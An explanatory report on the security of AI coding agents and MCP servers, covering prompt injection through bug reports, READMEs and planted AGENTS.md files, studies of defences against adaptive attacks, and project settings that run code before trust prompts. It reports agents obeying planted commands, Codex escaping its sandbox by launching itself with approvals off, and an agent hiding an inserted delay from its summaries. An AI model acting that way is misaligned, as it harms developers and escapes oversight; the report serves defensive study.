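# Security of AI coding agents and MCP servers, and whether vendors can make them secure from the outset

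## How coding agents and MCP work, and what "secure from the outset" would mean

An AI coding agent is a language model in a program that lets it read files, edit code and run commands to finish a task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Agents grew out of simpler tools. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) dates line-by-line code completion to 2020–2022, chat assistants to 2022–2024 and agents to the years since. A completion tool could suggest bad code, but a person had to accept it and run it. An agent runs code itself, usually on the developer's machine and under the developer's account.

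The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. An agent can use it to read an issue tracker, query a database or post a message. Each connection lets the agent do more, and often exposes it to more text that strangers could have written. Researchers have found serious flaws in agents and in MCP servers, and vendors have fixed many of them. Whether vendors could have prevented these flaws, or at least made them harmless, depends on how the parts of these systems work together.

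### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a customer of a web shop reports that login fails after a password reset. The shop's developer opens the project folder in a terminal, starts a coding agent, pastes in the report and asks for a fix.

The harness, the ordinary software around the model, places that request in a much longer input before sending it to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what OpenAI's harness includes: standing instructions for the model, a list of tools with a prose description of each, a message about which files and network connections the shell may use, any instructions from the user's configuration files, and the current folder. The developer's request comes last. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. Claude Code also loads project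 instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md and the agent's saved notes from earlier sessions, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

A model can only produce text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Here the first call might use the shell tool to run the project's tests. The harness then determines whether to carry out the call. According to Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a user can list tools that the harness always blocks and tools that it approves without asking, and the permission mode determines how most other calls are handled. In manual mode, Claude Code prompts the developer for permission before each file edit or shell command. In auto mode, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it classifies as risky. New interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode.

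If the call passes, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the input and queries the model again. In a similar example from Anthropic, the model first requests a test run, which returns three failures. It then reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, runs the tests again and sees them pass. Its last reply contains no tool call, which ends the loop. If a call is refused, the model receives a rejection message as text and typically tries another approach, so the refusal stops that action but not the task.

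The model receives all new information through this one growing sequence of text. Codex labels a command's output as output and links it to the call that produced it, which helps the model identify where the text came from. But nothing in the loop prevents a sentence in a test log or a customer's report from influencing the next tool call. When an attacker plants such a sentence and the model follows it, the attack is called a prompt injection.

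The sequence also has a limited length. When it grows too long, the harness replaces older material with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation can be lost. For example, a developer's instruction "do not touch the production database" may be gone a few hours later. Rules that the harness enforces are not lost this way, because they are not part of the model's input.

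### The same task through an MCP server

Pasting reports by hand is tedious, so the developer connects the agent to the shop's issue tracker through MCP. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) calculates that ten AI applications and a hundred tools could need a thousand separate integrations without a common standard. With MCP, each application and each tool implements the protocol once, for a total of 110 implementations.

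An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an AI application. The application has a separate MCP client for each server it connects to, and the client passes on the model's requests. The architecture overview of the Model Context Protocol describes two kinds of connection. For a local server, the client starts a program on the developer's machine and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output (the stdio transport). A remote server runs elsewhere, and the client reaches it over HTTP, often with a token that the user granted through OAuth, the web standard for giving a program limited access to an account. A server for local files would normally run locally, while the error-monitoring company Sentry runs its official server remotely.

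Reduced to essentials, the exchange for the bug report looks like this:

```
client to server:  {"method": "tools/list"}

server to client:  {"tools": [{
                      "name": "get_issue",
                      "description": "Return the text and comments of an issue",
                      "inputSchema": {"number": "integer"}}]}

client to server:  {"method": "tools/call",
                    "params": {"name": "get_issue",
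                               "arguments": {"number": 482}}}

server to client:  {"content": [{
                      "type": "text",
                      "text": "Login fails after a password reset. ..."}]}
```

Real messages also carry identifiers, a protocol version and the client's name. Since the July 2026 revision announced in Model Context Protocol (2026), each request is self-contained and needs no opening handshake. The harness passes the tool's name and description to the model, the model generates a call to fetch issue 482, and the client forwards the call. The harness then adds the result to the model's input, including the customer's words, which the developer has not read.

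In the design of the Model Context Protocol, each client talks to exactly one server and maintains the security boundary between that server and the others. But the application then combines the tools of all connected servers into one registry for the model. Text from the issue tracker and a tool that sends e-mail can therefore end up in the same input, even if the clients keep the two servers separate.

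The specification leaves much of human control to whoever builds the application. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a tool call. In technical standards, SHOULD marks a strong recommendation and MUST an obligation. The specification uses MUST for a narrower rule, that a client must not believe a server's own labels about how a tool behaves unless it trusts the server. An agent's sandbox, the set of outside restrictions on what a program can reach, may not cover MCP tools either. Bolin wrote in January 2026 that Codex's sandbox covered only Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers had to enforce their own limits.

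MCP has spread quickly. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of the protocol's software libraries in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated builds fetch the same library repeatedly. Tool calls are a better sign of real activity, and *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January. The foundation has housed the protocol since December 2025, so it has an interest in reporting growth.

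The number of servers has grown even faster than downloads. *The Complete Guide* counted 64,935 in the official registry on 15 November 2026, up from close to 2,000 a year earlier. The number in use is less clear. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* had 78,140 listings on 5 December 2026 but could measure installs for only 24,806 of them. Ten listings accounted for about 65% of the measured installs. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported that the company's curated directory had over 950 servers and millions of daily users in July.

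### What the agent holds, and who can write to it

By the time it starts on the login bug, the agent has a lot within reach:

- **Files.** It can read and edit the project folder, and files elsewhere if the developer permits.
- **Shell.** It can use build tools, package managers, scripts and, in Anthropic's description of Claude Code, any command that the developer could run.
- **Network.** It can search the web, download packages and call remote MCP servers. Any channel that fetches data can usually carry data out as well.
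- **Credentials.** Developers' machines tend to hold SSH keys, cloud tokens and passwords in files or environment variables. A command that runs under the developer's account can normally read them, whether or not the task has any use for them.

On the other side are the people who might write something the agent reads. The customer who filed the report is one. On a public project anyone with a free account can open an issue, comment on one or propose a code change. Maloyan and Namiot add the authors of README files, code comments, package manifests, online documentation and ordinary web pages, and they treat publishers of MCP servers and plugins as a more capable kind of attacker. None of these people needs to break into anything first. (Their abstract has 42 attack techniques and their introduction 31, so their categories are more useful than their totals.)

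In the bug fix, one component relies on another at the following points.

| Moment in the task | What relies on what | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The developer starts the agent in the project folder | The harness obeys settings and instruction files in the folder | Whoever last edited those files meant no harm |
| The harness builds the input | The model separates instructions from mere information | The model never takes a customer's sentence for the developer's |
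| The model proposes a command | The harness or a classifier judges the command from its text | The check interprets the command as the shell will |
| A permission prompt appears | The developer relies on the description on the screen | The description is complete, and the developer reads it |
| The shell runs the tests | The machine executes the project's scripts and the packages they load | Nobody has tampered with the scripts or the packages |
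| The client starts a local MCP server | The machine runs the server with the developer's privileges | The program is the intended one and its publisher is honest |
| The server lists its tools | The model takes the tool descriptions as guidance | The descriptions are accurate and remain so after an update |
| A remote server receives a call | The server accepts a token as proof of what the developer wants | The right program holds the token, and the developer wanted this call |

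Claude Code loads the start of its saved notes into every new session, so a false lesson that enters the notes on Monday can influence an unrelated task on Thursday.

Most rows of the table describe problems that software engineers faced long before language models, and they have some remedies for them, such as verifying downloads, parsing commands properly and checking who holds a token. Separating instructions from information is different. Maloyan and Namiot trace the difficulty to the model itself, which processes both through the same neural pathway. A vendor can train a model to confuse them less often, but can't fix the problem by correcting a line of code.

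### Three tests of "secure from the outset"

The phrase can mean several things, and a product may pass on one meaning and fail on another.

**No exploitable flaw at release** is the strictest reading of "secure from the outset" and probably the one most buyers have in mind. Hardly any large program meets it. Testing can reveal flaws but cannot show that none remain, and an attacker needs only one. A coding agent also depends on a shell, an operating system and hundreds of packages that its vendor did not write, and new attack techniques can make code exploitable that looked harmless at release. Engineers have mathematically proved some small, critical programs correct, but a proof covers only the properties that someone has specified. Nobody has precisely specified which instructions a coding agent should obey, so this kind of proof is not yet possible for the model.

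**A design can rule out whole classes of flaw.** Databases are the standard example. If a program pastes a customer's name into a database command, a cleverly chosen "name" can change the command. Programmers once tried to filter out dangerous names and kept missing some. The lasting remedy was to send the command and the name separately, so that no name can act as a command. Applied to the login bug, the same idea would mean that the part of the agent that reads the customer's report cannot send anything out. Nothing written in the report could then lead to theft, though it might still cause other harm. Such an agent can do less, and the main dispute over these designs is how much less.

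**Default settings should limit the damage when one part fails.** This test assumes that someone has already fooled the model. If commands run in a sandbox that can reach only one version-controlled folder and no network, the attacker can only damage code that the developer can restore. If commands can also reach the developer's cloud tokens and the internet, the company could lose its customer data because of the same mistake. The test concerns defaults because many people never change them, and protections that users must find and switch on mainly help those who already worry about security.

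"Secure by design", as security specialists use the term, covers the second and third tests: whole classes of flaw cannot occur or cannot do serious harm, and safety does not depend on each user's care. Fixing flaws quickly also helps customers, but a product whose vendor fixes every reported flaw within a day may still fail all three tests.

### What a count of CVEs measures

Evidence on the first test usually comes as a list of CVEs. A CVE number is a public identifier for one known software flaw. For example, CVE-2025-53773 is a flaw in GitHub Copilot that Microsoft patched in August 2025. Many vendors can assign CVE numbers for their own products. The number doesn't indicate how severe a flaw is. Severity is usually measured with CVSS, a score from 0 to 10 based on whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, how difficult the attack is, what privileges it requires, whether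 the victim has to do something first, and how badly it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. Scores of 7.0 to 8.9 are rated high, and scores of 9.0 or above are rated critical.

Agents don't fit this scheme well. Under version 3.1 of CVSS, a flaw that lets a stranger on the internet easily take full control of a machine, without any action by the victim, typically scores 9.8. If the victim must act first, the score falls to 8.8 and the label changes from critical to high. Scorers could reasonably disagree about whether our developer "acted" by asking the agent to fix issue 482, and their decision may determine whether a headline calls the flaw critical. The base score also leaves out how many people run the software and whether anyone is attacking it.

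Advisory totals need even more careful interpretation. *The Complete Guide* counted 87 security advisories in 13 official MCP repositories between 1 January and 15 November 2026, 39 of them high or critical. (An advisory is a maintainer's public notice of a flaw, often with a CVE number.) That is a lot of flaws in code that other people build on, but it is also what one would expect when many researchers examine a popular project whose maintainers publish what they fix. The registry gained 16,264 new servers in October 2026 alone, and a new server that nobody has examined will have no advisories even if it has serious flaws.

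Reporting habits also distort CVE totals. A vendor can fix a hosted service without its users doing anything, and may never request a CVE number. One mistake in a shared library can appear as one CVE or a dozen, depending on how many products file separately. Counts are more informative when the same people test many products in the same way, or when someone reads the entries and sorts them by cause. Several CVEs for variants of one mistake suggest that the design still permits it, which is more relevant to the second test than any total.

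## Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

In the bug fix, the customer's report is harder to guard against than a tampered package or a misread command, because nothing in the model forces it to treat the customer's words as information and the developer's as instructions.

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and computes how likely each possible next token is. The labels that show where a piece of text came from are also tokens, so they only influence those probabilities. The model has no separate mechanism that blocks a tool call when the instruction for it came from an untrusted part of the input.

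That matters because a coding agent reads so much untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than its user or operator could have written.

### An injection in the bug-fixing example

Suppose that the person who files issue 482 is a thief who wants the web shop's cloud credentials. The attack could go like this:

1. The thief writes a believable report of a login failure. Below the symptoms comes a section laid out like the tracker's own advice, which presents a certain command as the usual fix. The command installs a package that the thief has published.
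2. The developer asks the agent to fix issue 482. The agent fetches the report through the MCP server, and the harness appends it to the model's input as tool output.
3. The model generates its next step. Bug reports often contain sensible suggestions, so running the suggested command is a likely continuation, and the model writes a tool call for the shell.
4. The harness checks the call. Developers install packages all the time. If the developer has allowed such commands, or a classifier finds nothing risky in this one, the call passes.
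5. The package's code runs under the developer's account, reads the cloud credentials and sends them to the thief. Security specialists call this last act exfiltration.
6. The agent goes on to repair the login bug. The tests pass, and the developer sees a finished task.

The model made the mistake of treating a stranger's suggestion as part of its task. The harness and the machine then determined how much damage the mistake did.

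Tenet, a security firm, tried almost exactly this in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Tenet's researchers planted a fake error report in Sentry, the error-monitoring service, with a command in a "Resolution" section that looked like Sentry's own advice. When a developer asked the agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues, it fetched the report over MCP and ran the command. Tenet reports that the attack succeeded in 85% of attempts and worked on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

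An application sends its errors to Sentry at an address called a DSN. Anyone who knows the address can send a report too, so planting the report required no break-in. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that Tenet found 2,388 organizations with exposed DSNs, and that agents at more than 100 companies ran its test code. Security firms benefit from alarming numbers, so the 85% figure deserves some caution, but the attack requires little more than a way to submit text.

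Attackers can also hide instructions in a project's README file. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes tests of this attack on agents built on Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The malicious instructions succeeded about 84% of the time when written as direct commands, and less often when written as suggestions. They succeeded about 91% of the time when placed two links away from the README. Reading the files first may not help much, since the study's fifteen human reviewers missed the hidden instructions.

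Asking an agent to review code for security flaws can itself expose the user to an attack. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack in which the user only asks Claude Code or Codex to check a third-party library for flaws, and text in the library leads the agent to run the attacker's code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* dates the brief to 8 July 2026 and attributes it to Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov. They demonstrated the attack with Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, among others. The demonstration doesn't give a success rate, but it shows that the problem persists in models newer than those of 2025.

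### Why the remedy for databases does not carry over

SQL injection is a flaw that lets someone change a database command by entering a specially written name. Parameterized queries prevent this because the database receives the command separately from the name and settles the command's structure before filling in the name.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C warns that comparing the two attacks misleads even people who know web security well. Databases distinguish instructions, which they carry out, from data, which they store or use in a query, and parameterized queries enforce that distinction. A language model doesn't make this distinction. It only predicts the next token, and any text in its input can influence the output. David C therefore considers it "very possible" that nobody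 will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

A name stored in a database should never act as a command, but a bug report must influence what the agent does. If the customer writes that login fails only after two password resets in a row, the developer wants the agent to reset the password twice. Ignoring every instruction in the report would protect the agent from an attacker's instructions, but it would also prevent the agent from reproducing the bug. Even if the customer's words were perfectly labeled, the agent would still have to decide which of the customer's suggestions to follow.

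David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In an ordinary confused deputy flaw, a program with high privileges misuses them on behalf of someone with lower ones. A programmer can fix this by making the program check whose request it is serving, but a model cannot reliably make that check. Designers should therefore assume that someone will eventually confuse the model, and ask what an attacker could do with direct control of the agent's tools. If the possible harm is unacceptable, ordinary software has to restrict those tools, or the job may not suit a language model.

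SQL injection was known in the 1990s but peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases without adopting the remedy. The NCSC post warns of a similar wave of breaches from prompt injection as companies build language models into most of their software, with no complete remedy available.

### How often coding agents obey

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how two coding editors, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, respond to malicious instructions when running models including Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers took rule files that developers share online, which contain guidance such as naming conventions, and paired them with small, popular GitHub projects. They then inserted 314 different attack texts into the rule files. The commands in these texts came from a public collection of security tests and covered 70 techniques from MITRE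 ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what intruders do.

The test program, AIShellJack, gave the editor a normal coding task and recorded the commands it ran. An attack counted as a success if the editor ran the malicious command or an equivalent one. Success rates ranged from 41% to 84%.

Two choices by Liu and colleagues probably raised these figures. They assumed that the developer lets the editor run commands without confirmation, which they describe as common practice, and they put the attacks in rule files, which exist to instruct the agent. The results therefore show how often an editor rejects a harmful order from an apparently legitimate source, but not how often it would obey a sentence in a bug report.

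A benchmark by Singh, Yang and Chen at Concordia University comes closer to answering that question. Daniel Vaughan's *IssueTrojanBench* (2026) describes how they turned six issues from two real projects into 696 malicious variants, and reports that 79% of the attacks succeeded. Six issues is a small sample, and many of the variants must resemble one another, so the rate might be quite different for other projects.

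### The planted file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reports that in October 2026 the firm's software stopped a coding agent on a customer's machine from installing function-color, a package that researchers had already identified as malicious. The agent was following an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. AGENTS.md is a common format for project instructions, which Codex reads at the start of a session. *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents. The figures come from Forever itself.

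Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever Security showed one possible route, in which a web page saves a file to Downloads under a name that the page's author picks. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the news site BleepingComputer tried the demonstration in several browsers. Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but displayed a notification, and Brave asked for approval, so the firm's description of the download as silent is a little too strong.

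The researchers then ran the attacker's file in an isolated virtual machine. Codex registered a supposed tool server in its own settings, with a start command that installed the package. These settings apply to the whole computer, so later sessions in any project would run the command again. Codex's sandbox blocked network access, but Cornelißen reports that Codex got around this by starting another copy of itself with approvals and the sandbox switched off.

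Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, quotes the headline result that "Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts". Most of those attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once. The figure therefore measures how often Codex carried out the attacker's command, which is the important part, rather than how often it infected a machine. It is also uncertain what the package would have done to the customer, because its campaign delivers malware to Windows systems, according to David, but the planted file launched the install with a macOS tool.

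The wording mattered a great deal. The file contained 13 KB of dull engineering guidelines, with the install step near the end. According to Markovic, Codex refuses a short request to install the same kind of package. Training evidently has some effect, but the attacker got around it by putting the instruction in a longer text.

For Claude Code the researchers wrote a different attack. Their file asked the agent to change a project setting so that its requests, which carry the user's login token, would go to a server they controlled. Claude Code made the change in about half of attempts, and it ran the researchers' code within the same session in about a fifth. The researchers found Claude much harder to fool, but the two attacks had different goals, so the 90% and 50% rates are not a fair comparison of the products.

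VPNLab.io's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commented, and that both companies advise users to start agents in the project's own folder. Forever Security writes that there is "nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch", since the agents worked as designed.

Codex follows AGENTS.md files only in trusted folders, and Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there. The mistake was to keep trusting a folder that any website can add files to. A vendor could exclude such folders, or ask the user again when a new instruction file appears. It could also prevent the agent from editing its own settings or launching a copy of itself without the sandbox. None of these changes requires a model that is better at recognizing malicious text.

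OpenAI had assessed a related attack earlier in the year. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, built a malicious software library that writes an AGENTS.md file whenever it detects Codex. The file instructs Codex to insert a five-minute delay into the developer's program and to leave the change out of its summaries. OpenAI concluded that the risk does not significantly exceed that of any compromised dependency, according to daily.dev's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. OpenAI has a point, because a library that can write files can already do plenty of harm. But in this attack the agent hides the change from the developer and writes the delay into the developer's own code, where it would remain even if the library were later removed.

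### Training, filters and attackers who adapt

Vendors and researchers have tried to make the model resist injected instructions. One approach trains it to give priority to the operator's instructions, then the user's, then any in tool output. Another puts a classifier in front of the model to block text that looks like an attack. The classifier is usually a smaller model trained on examples of injections. Simpler methods only change the prompt, for instance by marking off trusted text or repeating the user's request after the untrusted content.

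Many of these defences scored well when their inventors tested them against fixed lists of known attacks, but an attacker has no reason to stick to such a list. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defence they face. In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes candidate texts, scores how close each comes to success, and revises the best. The team also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

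Ten of the twelve defences target prompt injection. (The other two are meant to stop users from extracting harmful content.)

| Defence | How it works | Result of adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Above 95% success |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted content | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injections | Success in every case tested |
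| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate classifier screens the text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | A separate classifier screens the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a dummy task with a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for repeated tool calls | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

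On a fixed set of attacks, Nasr and colleagues had measured success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and the developers of Meta SecAlign had reported 2%. The main lesson of the study is that a fixed test measures resistance only to attacks that were already known, as the gap between 2% and 96% shows.

Classifiers struggle because many of the successful texts contained no obvious attack, only something like a plausible company policy that required the harmful action. A filter strict enough to stop these texts would also block a lot of legitimate text, including much of what appears in bug trackers.

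The percentages are not comparable, because each defence faced the benchmark that suited it. In the StruQ tests, for example, success meant only that the model produced a certain phrase. Few of the tasks resembled software development. The conditions also favoured the attackers, who had plenty of computing power and, against the classifiers, saw the confidence score after each try. Someone attacking a coding agent in practice may not see that score but can install the same agent, recreate the situation and practise in private. Human attackers needed less help than the automated search. On a subset of the scenarios, they succeeded in every one as a group, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

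Detectors are still useful because many real attackers are lazy and reuse known texts. Nasr and colleagues recommend them as a limited part of a broader defence. But using a detector doesn't justify giving the agent more privileges, because injections can still get through.

Maloyan and Namiot put the success rate of adaptive attacks against the best defences at over 85%, a figure often quoted without context. They reviewed 78 studies and ran no tests themselves. The body of their review uses a very similar number for a different measurement, the share of attacks in one benchmark that compromised at least one of several platforms. Their table of defences also differs from the study it cites, by Nasr and colleagues. It gives 89% for PIGuard where the study reports 71%, and it includes two detectors that the study did not test. The review's general conclusion that adaptive attackers usually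 win agrees with the original results, but it is unclear what the 85% measures.

### What a low success rate is worth

Vendors publish their own injection scores in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Maloyan and Namiot cite the card for Claude 3.7, an early-2025 model that blocked 88% of injections in Anthropic's internal test. Anthropic has replaced that model several times since, so the number does not describe Claude Code today. The same model can also score very differently depending on whether the attacks were fixed or adaptive, how many attempts each attack was allowed, and whether the test included the classifiers and permission checks that surround the model in the finished product.

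If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 1% per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
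| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A coding agent may hold the credentials to a company's cloud account, and an attacker needs to steal them only once. A defence that blocks 99% of attacks is therefore not enough, though it would be excellent against spam, where an occasional missed message does little damage.

Attempts are independent if the outcome of one doesn't change the chance that the next succeeds, and real attempts often violate this. If half of all installations block every attempt and the other half let 2% through, the average success rate is still 1%. But the chance that at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen installation succeeds is only about 43%, because half of the installations can't be breached this way. In the extreme case, where one text in a hundred always works and the rest never do, sending the same text 100 times is no more likely to succeed than sending it once.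 Failed attempts can also alert the defender, so David C recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine the attack.

An attacker who revises the text after each failure makes the next attempt more likely to succeed, so the risk can climb well above 63%. Testing on a private copy of the agent also keeps the failures out of the defender's logs. The thief may have tried a thousand drafts before the web shop receives its first malicious report.

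If 10,000 agents read the same planted text and each has a 1% chance of obeying it, the expected number of victims is 100. Correlation between the agents makes the actual number harder to predict but doesn't change the average, so it hardly matters to an attacker who doesn't care which company is compromised.

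## Project files and settings that run code

An attacker who supplies the whole project folder may not need to manipulate the model. When a developer starts a coding agent, the harness reads settings from the current folder, and some of those settings specify programs to run. The attacker's program can therefore be running on the developer's machine before the harness sends anything to the model.

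Teams use such settings to share a working setup. In the web shop, one developer configures the code formatter, the test database and the connection to the issue tracker, then saves the configuration in the project. Every colleague who copies the project gets the same setup, just as anyone who copies a stranger's project gets the settings the stranger saved in it.

### Settings that start programs

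| Kind of setting | Ordinary use | How it can run a program |
|---|---|---|
| Hooks | Format a file after each edit | The harness runs a command at a fixed moment, such as the start of a session |
| MCP configuration | Connect the agent to the team's tools | The harness starts each local MCP server with the command in the file |
| Environment variables | Select a test database | A changed value can alter which program starts when the harness calls one by name |
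| Editor tasks | Compile the project | The editor runs the task when the folder opens |
| Git configuration | Speed up Git in a large project | Git starts a helper program that the folder's own configuration names |

Even environment variables, which look the most harmless of these, can make an agent run a project's code. They are named values that a program passes to the programs it starts. One of them, PATH, lists the folders in which the computer looks for a program. When Claude Code starts, it runs Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes a test project whose settings put one of its own folders first in PATH, so Claude Code ran the researchers' program, also named git, instead. That program then passed the call to the real Git, and the session continued as usual. In Codex, the researchers used MCP configuration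 to present a program as a server, and Codex started it as soon as they opened the project. The researchers had trusted the folder in both tests, but neither attack needed a response from the model or approval of a shell command.

The model makes no decision here, so better training would not help. The success rates of prompt injection don't apply either, because a hook that runs at the start of a session runs every time.

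Criminals already use this method. Datadog, which sells monitoring for coding agents, cites a campaign that Microsoft described. In that campaign, fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust a project, and Visual Studio Code then ran a task from it. In another case, three malicious packages installed Claude Code hooks that ran whenever the developer reopened the compromised project.

### What ran before the trust question

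Tools usually protect users through workspace trust, which asks them to confirm that a project folder is safe before the tool obeys the settings inside it. This works only if nothing in the folder takes effect before users answer and they know what agreeing will allow. Claude Code met neither condition in 2025.

Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, report three findings by Check Point, a security firm. The first was that accepting Claude Code's trust dialog allowed a project's hooks to run without further confirmation. They put a hook in a test project, started Claude Code and accepted the dialog, and the hook immediately opened a calculator. They had expected a second prompt because the dialog mentioned executing files "with your permission". In an advisory that appears in Vulners' *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning*,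 Anthropic conceded that the warning had not properly explained what accepting it allowed. Anthropic fixed the problem in August 2025 by rewriting the warning.

The other two flaws took effect before the user had answered.

| Order | CVE-2025-59536 | CVE-2026-21852 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer clones a project and starts Claude Code in its folder | The developer does the same |
| 2 | Claude Code reads a project setting that approves the project's MCP servers in advance | Claude Code reads a project setting that replaces the address of Anthropic's servers with the attacker's |
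| 3 | Claude Code runs the servers' start commands | Claude Code sends its first requests to the attacker, each with the developer's API key |
| 4 | The developer reads the trust question | The developer reads the trust question |

In the test of CVE-2025-59536, the calculator opened on top of the unanswered dialog. Answering no would have come too late in either case.

The stolen API key could harm others besides the developer who lost it. Whoever holds the key can use Anthropic's models at the owner's expense and access the files that a team shares in its workspace on Anthropic's platform. The platform doesn't allow users to download uploaded files, but Donenfeld and Vanunu got around this by asking Claude to make a copy, which they could download.

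Both flaws let a project affect what Claude Code did before the user had decided whether to trust the project. Since September 2025, Claude Code has not started a project's MCP servers until the user approves them, even if the project's settings approve them in advance. Since December 2025, it has sent no API requests until the user accepts the trust dialog. The first fix took Anthropic 19 days and the second took two months.

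Adversa AI's *TrustFall* instead describes the December repair as a block on the address setting in project files. A delay, unlike a block, protects only people who answer no. Donenfeld and Vanunu's account seems more likely to be right, because in Forever Security's October 2026 test, the planted AGENTS.md file led Claude Code to use such a project setting to redirect its requests.

Similar flaws kept turning up. In *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, Nizry found that Claude Code ran a Git command before asking whether the user trusted the project, which let a malicious project start a program. Anthropic removed that command from the startup sequence in version 2.0.34. Nizry then found five other Git commands still running before the question in 2.0.50 and exploited one of them through Git's support for checking signatures. Claude Code also ran a script too early if the project's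 settings named it as the source of the API key. Anthropic had fixed all of these flaws by version 2.0.71, in December 2025.

A later flaw affected the trust check. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-40068*, Claude Code read a Git file inside the folder to identify which project the folder belonged to. If an attacker put the path of a project the developer already trusted in that file, Claude Code would skip asking whether to trust the folder. This is a familiar mistake, because the check relied on information from the folder it was checking. The flaw is harder to exploit because the attacker had to know or guess a trusted path.

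### Git configuration in seven agents

In September 2026 the security firm Manifold disclosed eight flaws, all based on Git configuration, in seven command-line agents. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) explains that Git has a performance setting, core.fsmonitor, whose value is a command for finding changed files. Git reads this setting from the project's own configuration and runs the command during routine operations, such as listing changes. The agents performed those operations in the background, outside their sandboxes and without a permission prompt.

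In Claude Code and Hermes Agent the attacker's command ran before the user had accepted the trust prompt. In Qwen Code it ran before the user had even logged in, and in Grok Build at the first keystroke. The vendors had got to very different points when Manifold retested on 1 September:

| Agent | What the vendor had done |
|---|---|
| goose | Fixed the flaw in version 1.44.0 and published an advisory |
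| Codex | Fixed the command-line version in 0.131.0, fixed the desktop apps, and published three CVEs on 1 September |
| Cursor | Shipped a fix |
| Claude Code | Fixed the startup flaw by 2.1.196, but a second path, through its ultrareview command, remained open |
| Hermes Agent | Not yet shipped a fix |
| Qwen Code | Not yet shipped a fix |
| Grok Build | Not yet shipped a fix |

These attacks are harder to deliver than the ones Check Point found, because an ordinary clone does not copy a project's local Git configuration. The developer has to receive the project folder as files. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* quotes Manifold's examples, including a shared zip file and a USB stick, and notes that colleagues and consultants often share projects this way.

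The severity scores for Codex flaws are inconsistent. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) rates the core.fsmonitor flaw 7.3. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) gives 9.8 to a Codex Desktop flaw that involves a different Git setting, a filter that processes files. Both flaws require the victim to open a folder that the attacker has prepared, so the 9.8 is hard to justify.

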